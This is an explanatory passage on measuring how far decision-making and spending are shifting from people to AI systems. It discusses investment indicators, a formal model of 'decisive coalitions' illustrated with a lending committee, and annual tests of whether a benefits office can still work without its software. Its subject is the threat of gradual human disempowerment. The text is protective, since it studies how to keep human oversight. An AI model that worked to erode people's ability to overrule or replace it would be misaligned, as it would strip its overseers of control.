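| Attempts to return to human staff | They fail or cost too much | They succeed at a bearable cost |

Nobody seems to have published an economy-wide figure for how many corporate decisions AI makes or how much money it spends without supervision. Researchers have mostly collected data on how much AI people buy and use. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines figures on investment, adoption by firms, robots, data-centre electricity and jobs, and argues that no single indicator is enough. For example, corporate investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, which shows how much companies expect from AI but not whether they could overrule it. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, also gathers indicators for the economy, culture and society.

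Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, but it covers only one company.

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many people remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If a five-member lending committee needs three votes to approve a loan, its human members can still approve one on their own when AI systems cast two of the votes, but not when AI systems cast three. A survey that recorded only the rise in AI's share of the votes from 40% to 60% would not show that people had lost the power to approve a loan on their own.

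Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do the work. A benefits office could test this by switching off its software for one week a year and having staff decide the claims. If they finished 90% of the week's claims in the first year and 40% five years later, the office would know it was losing the ability to work without the software while it still had time to train more people.
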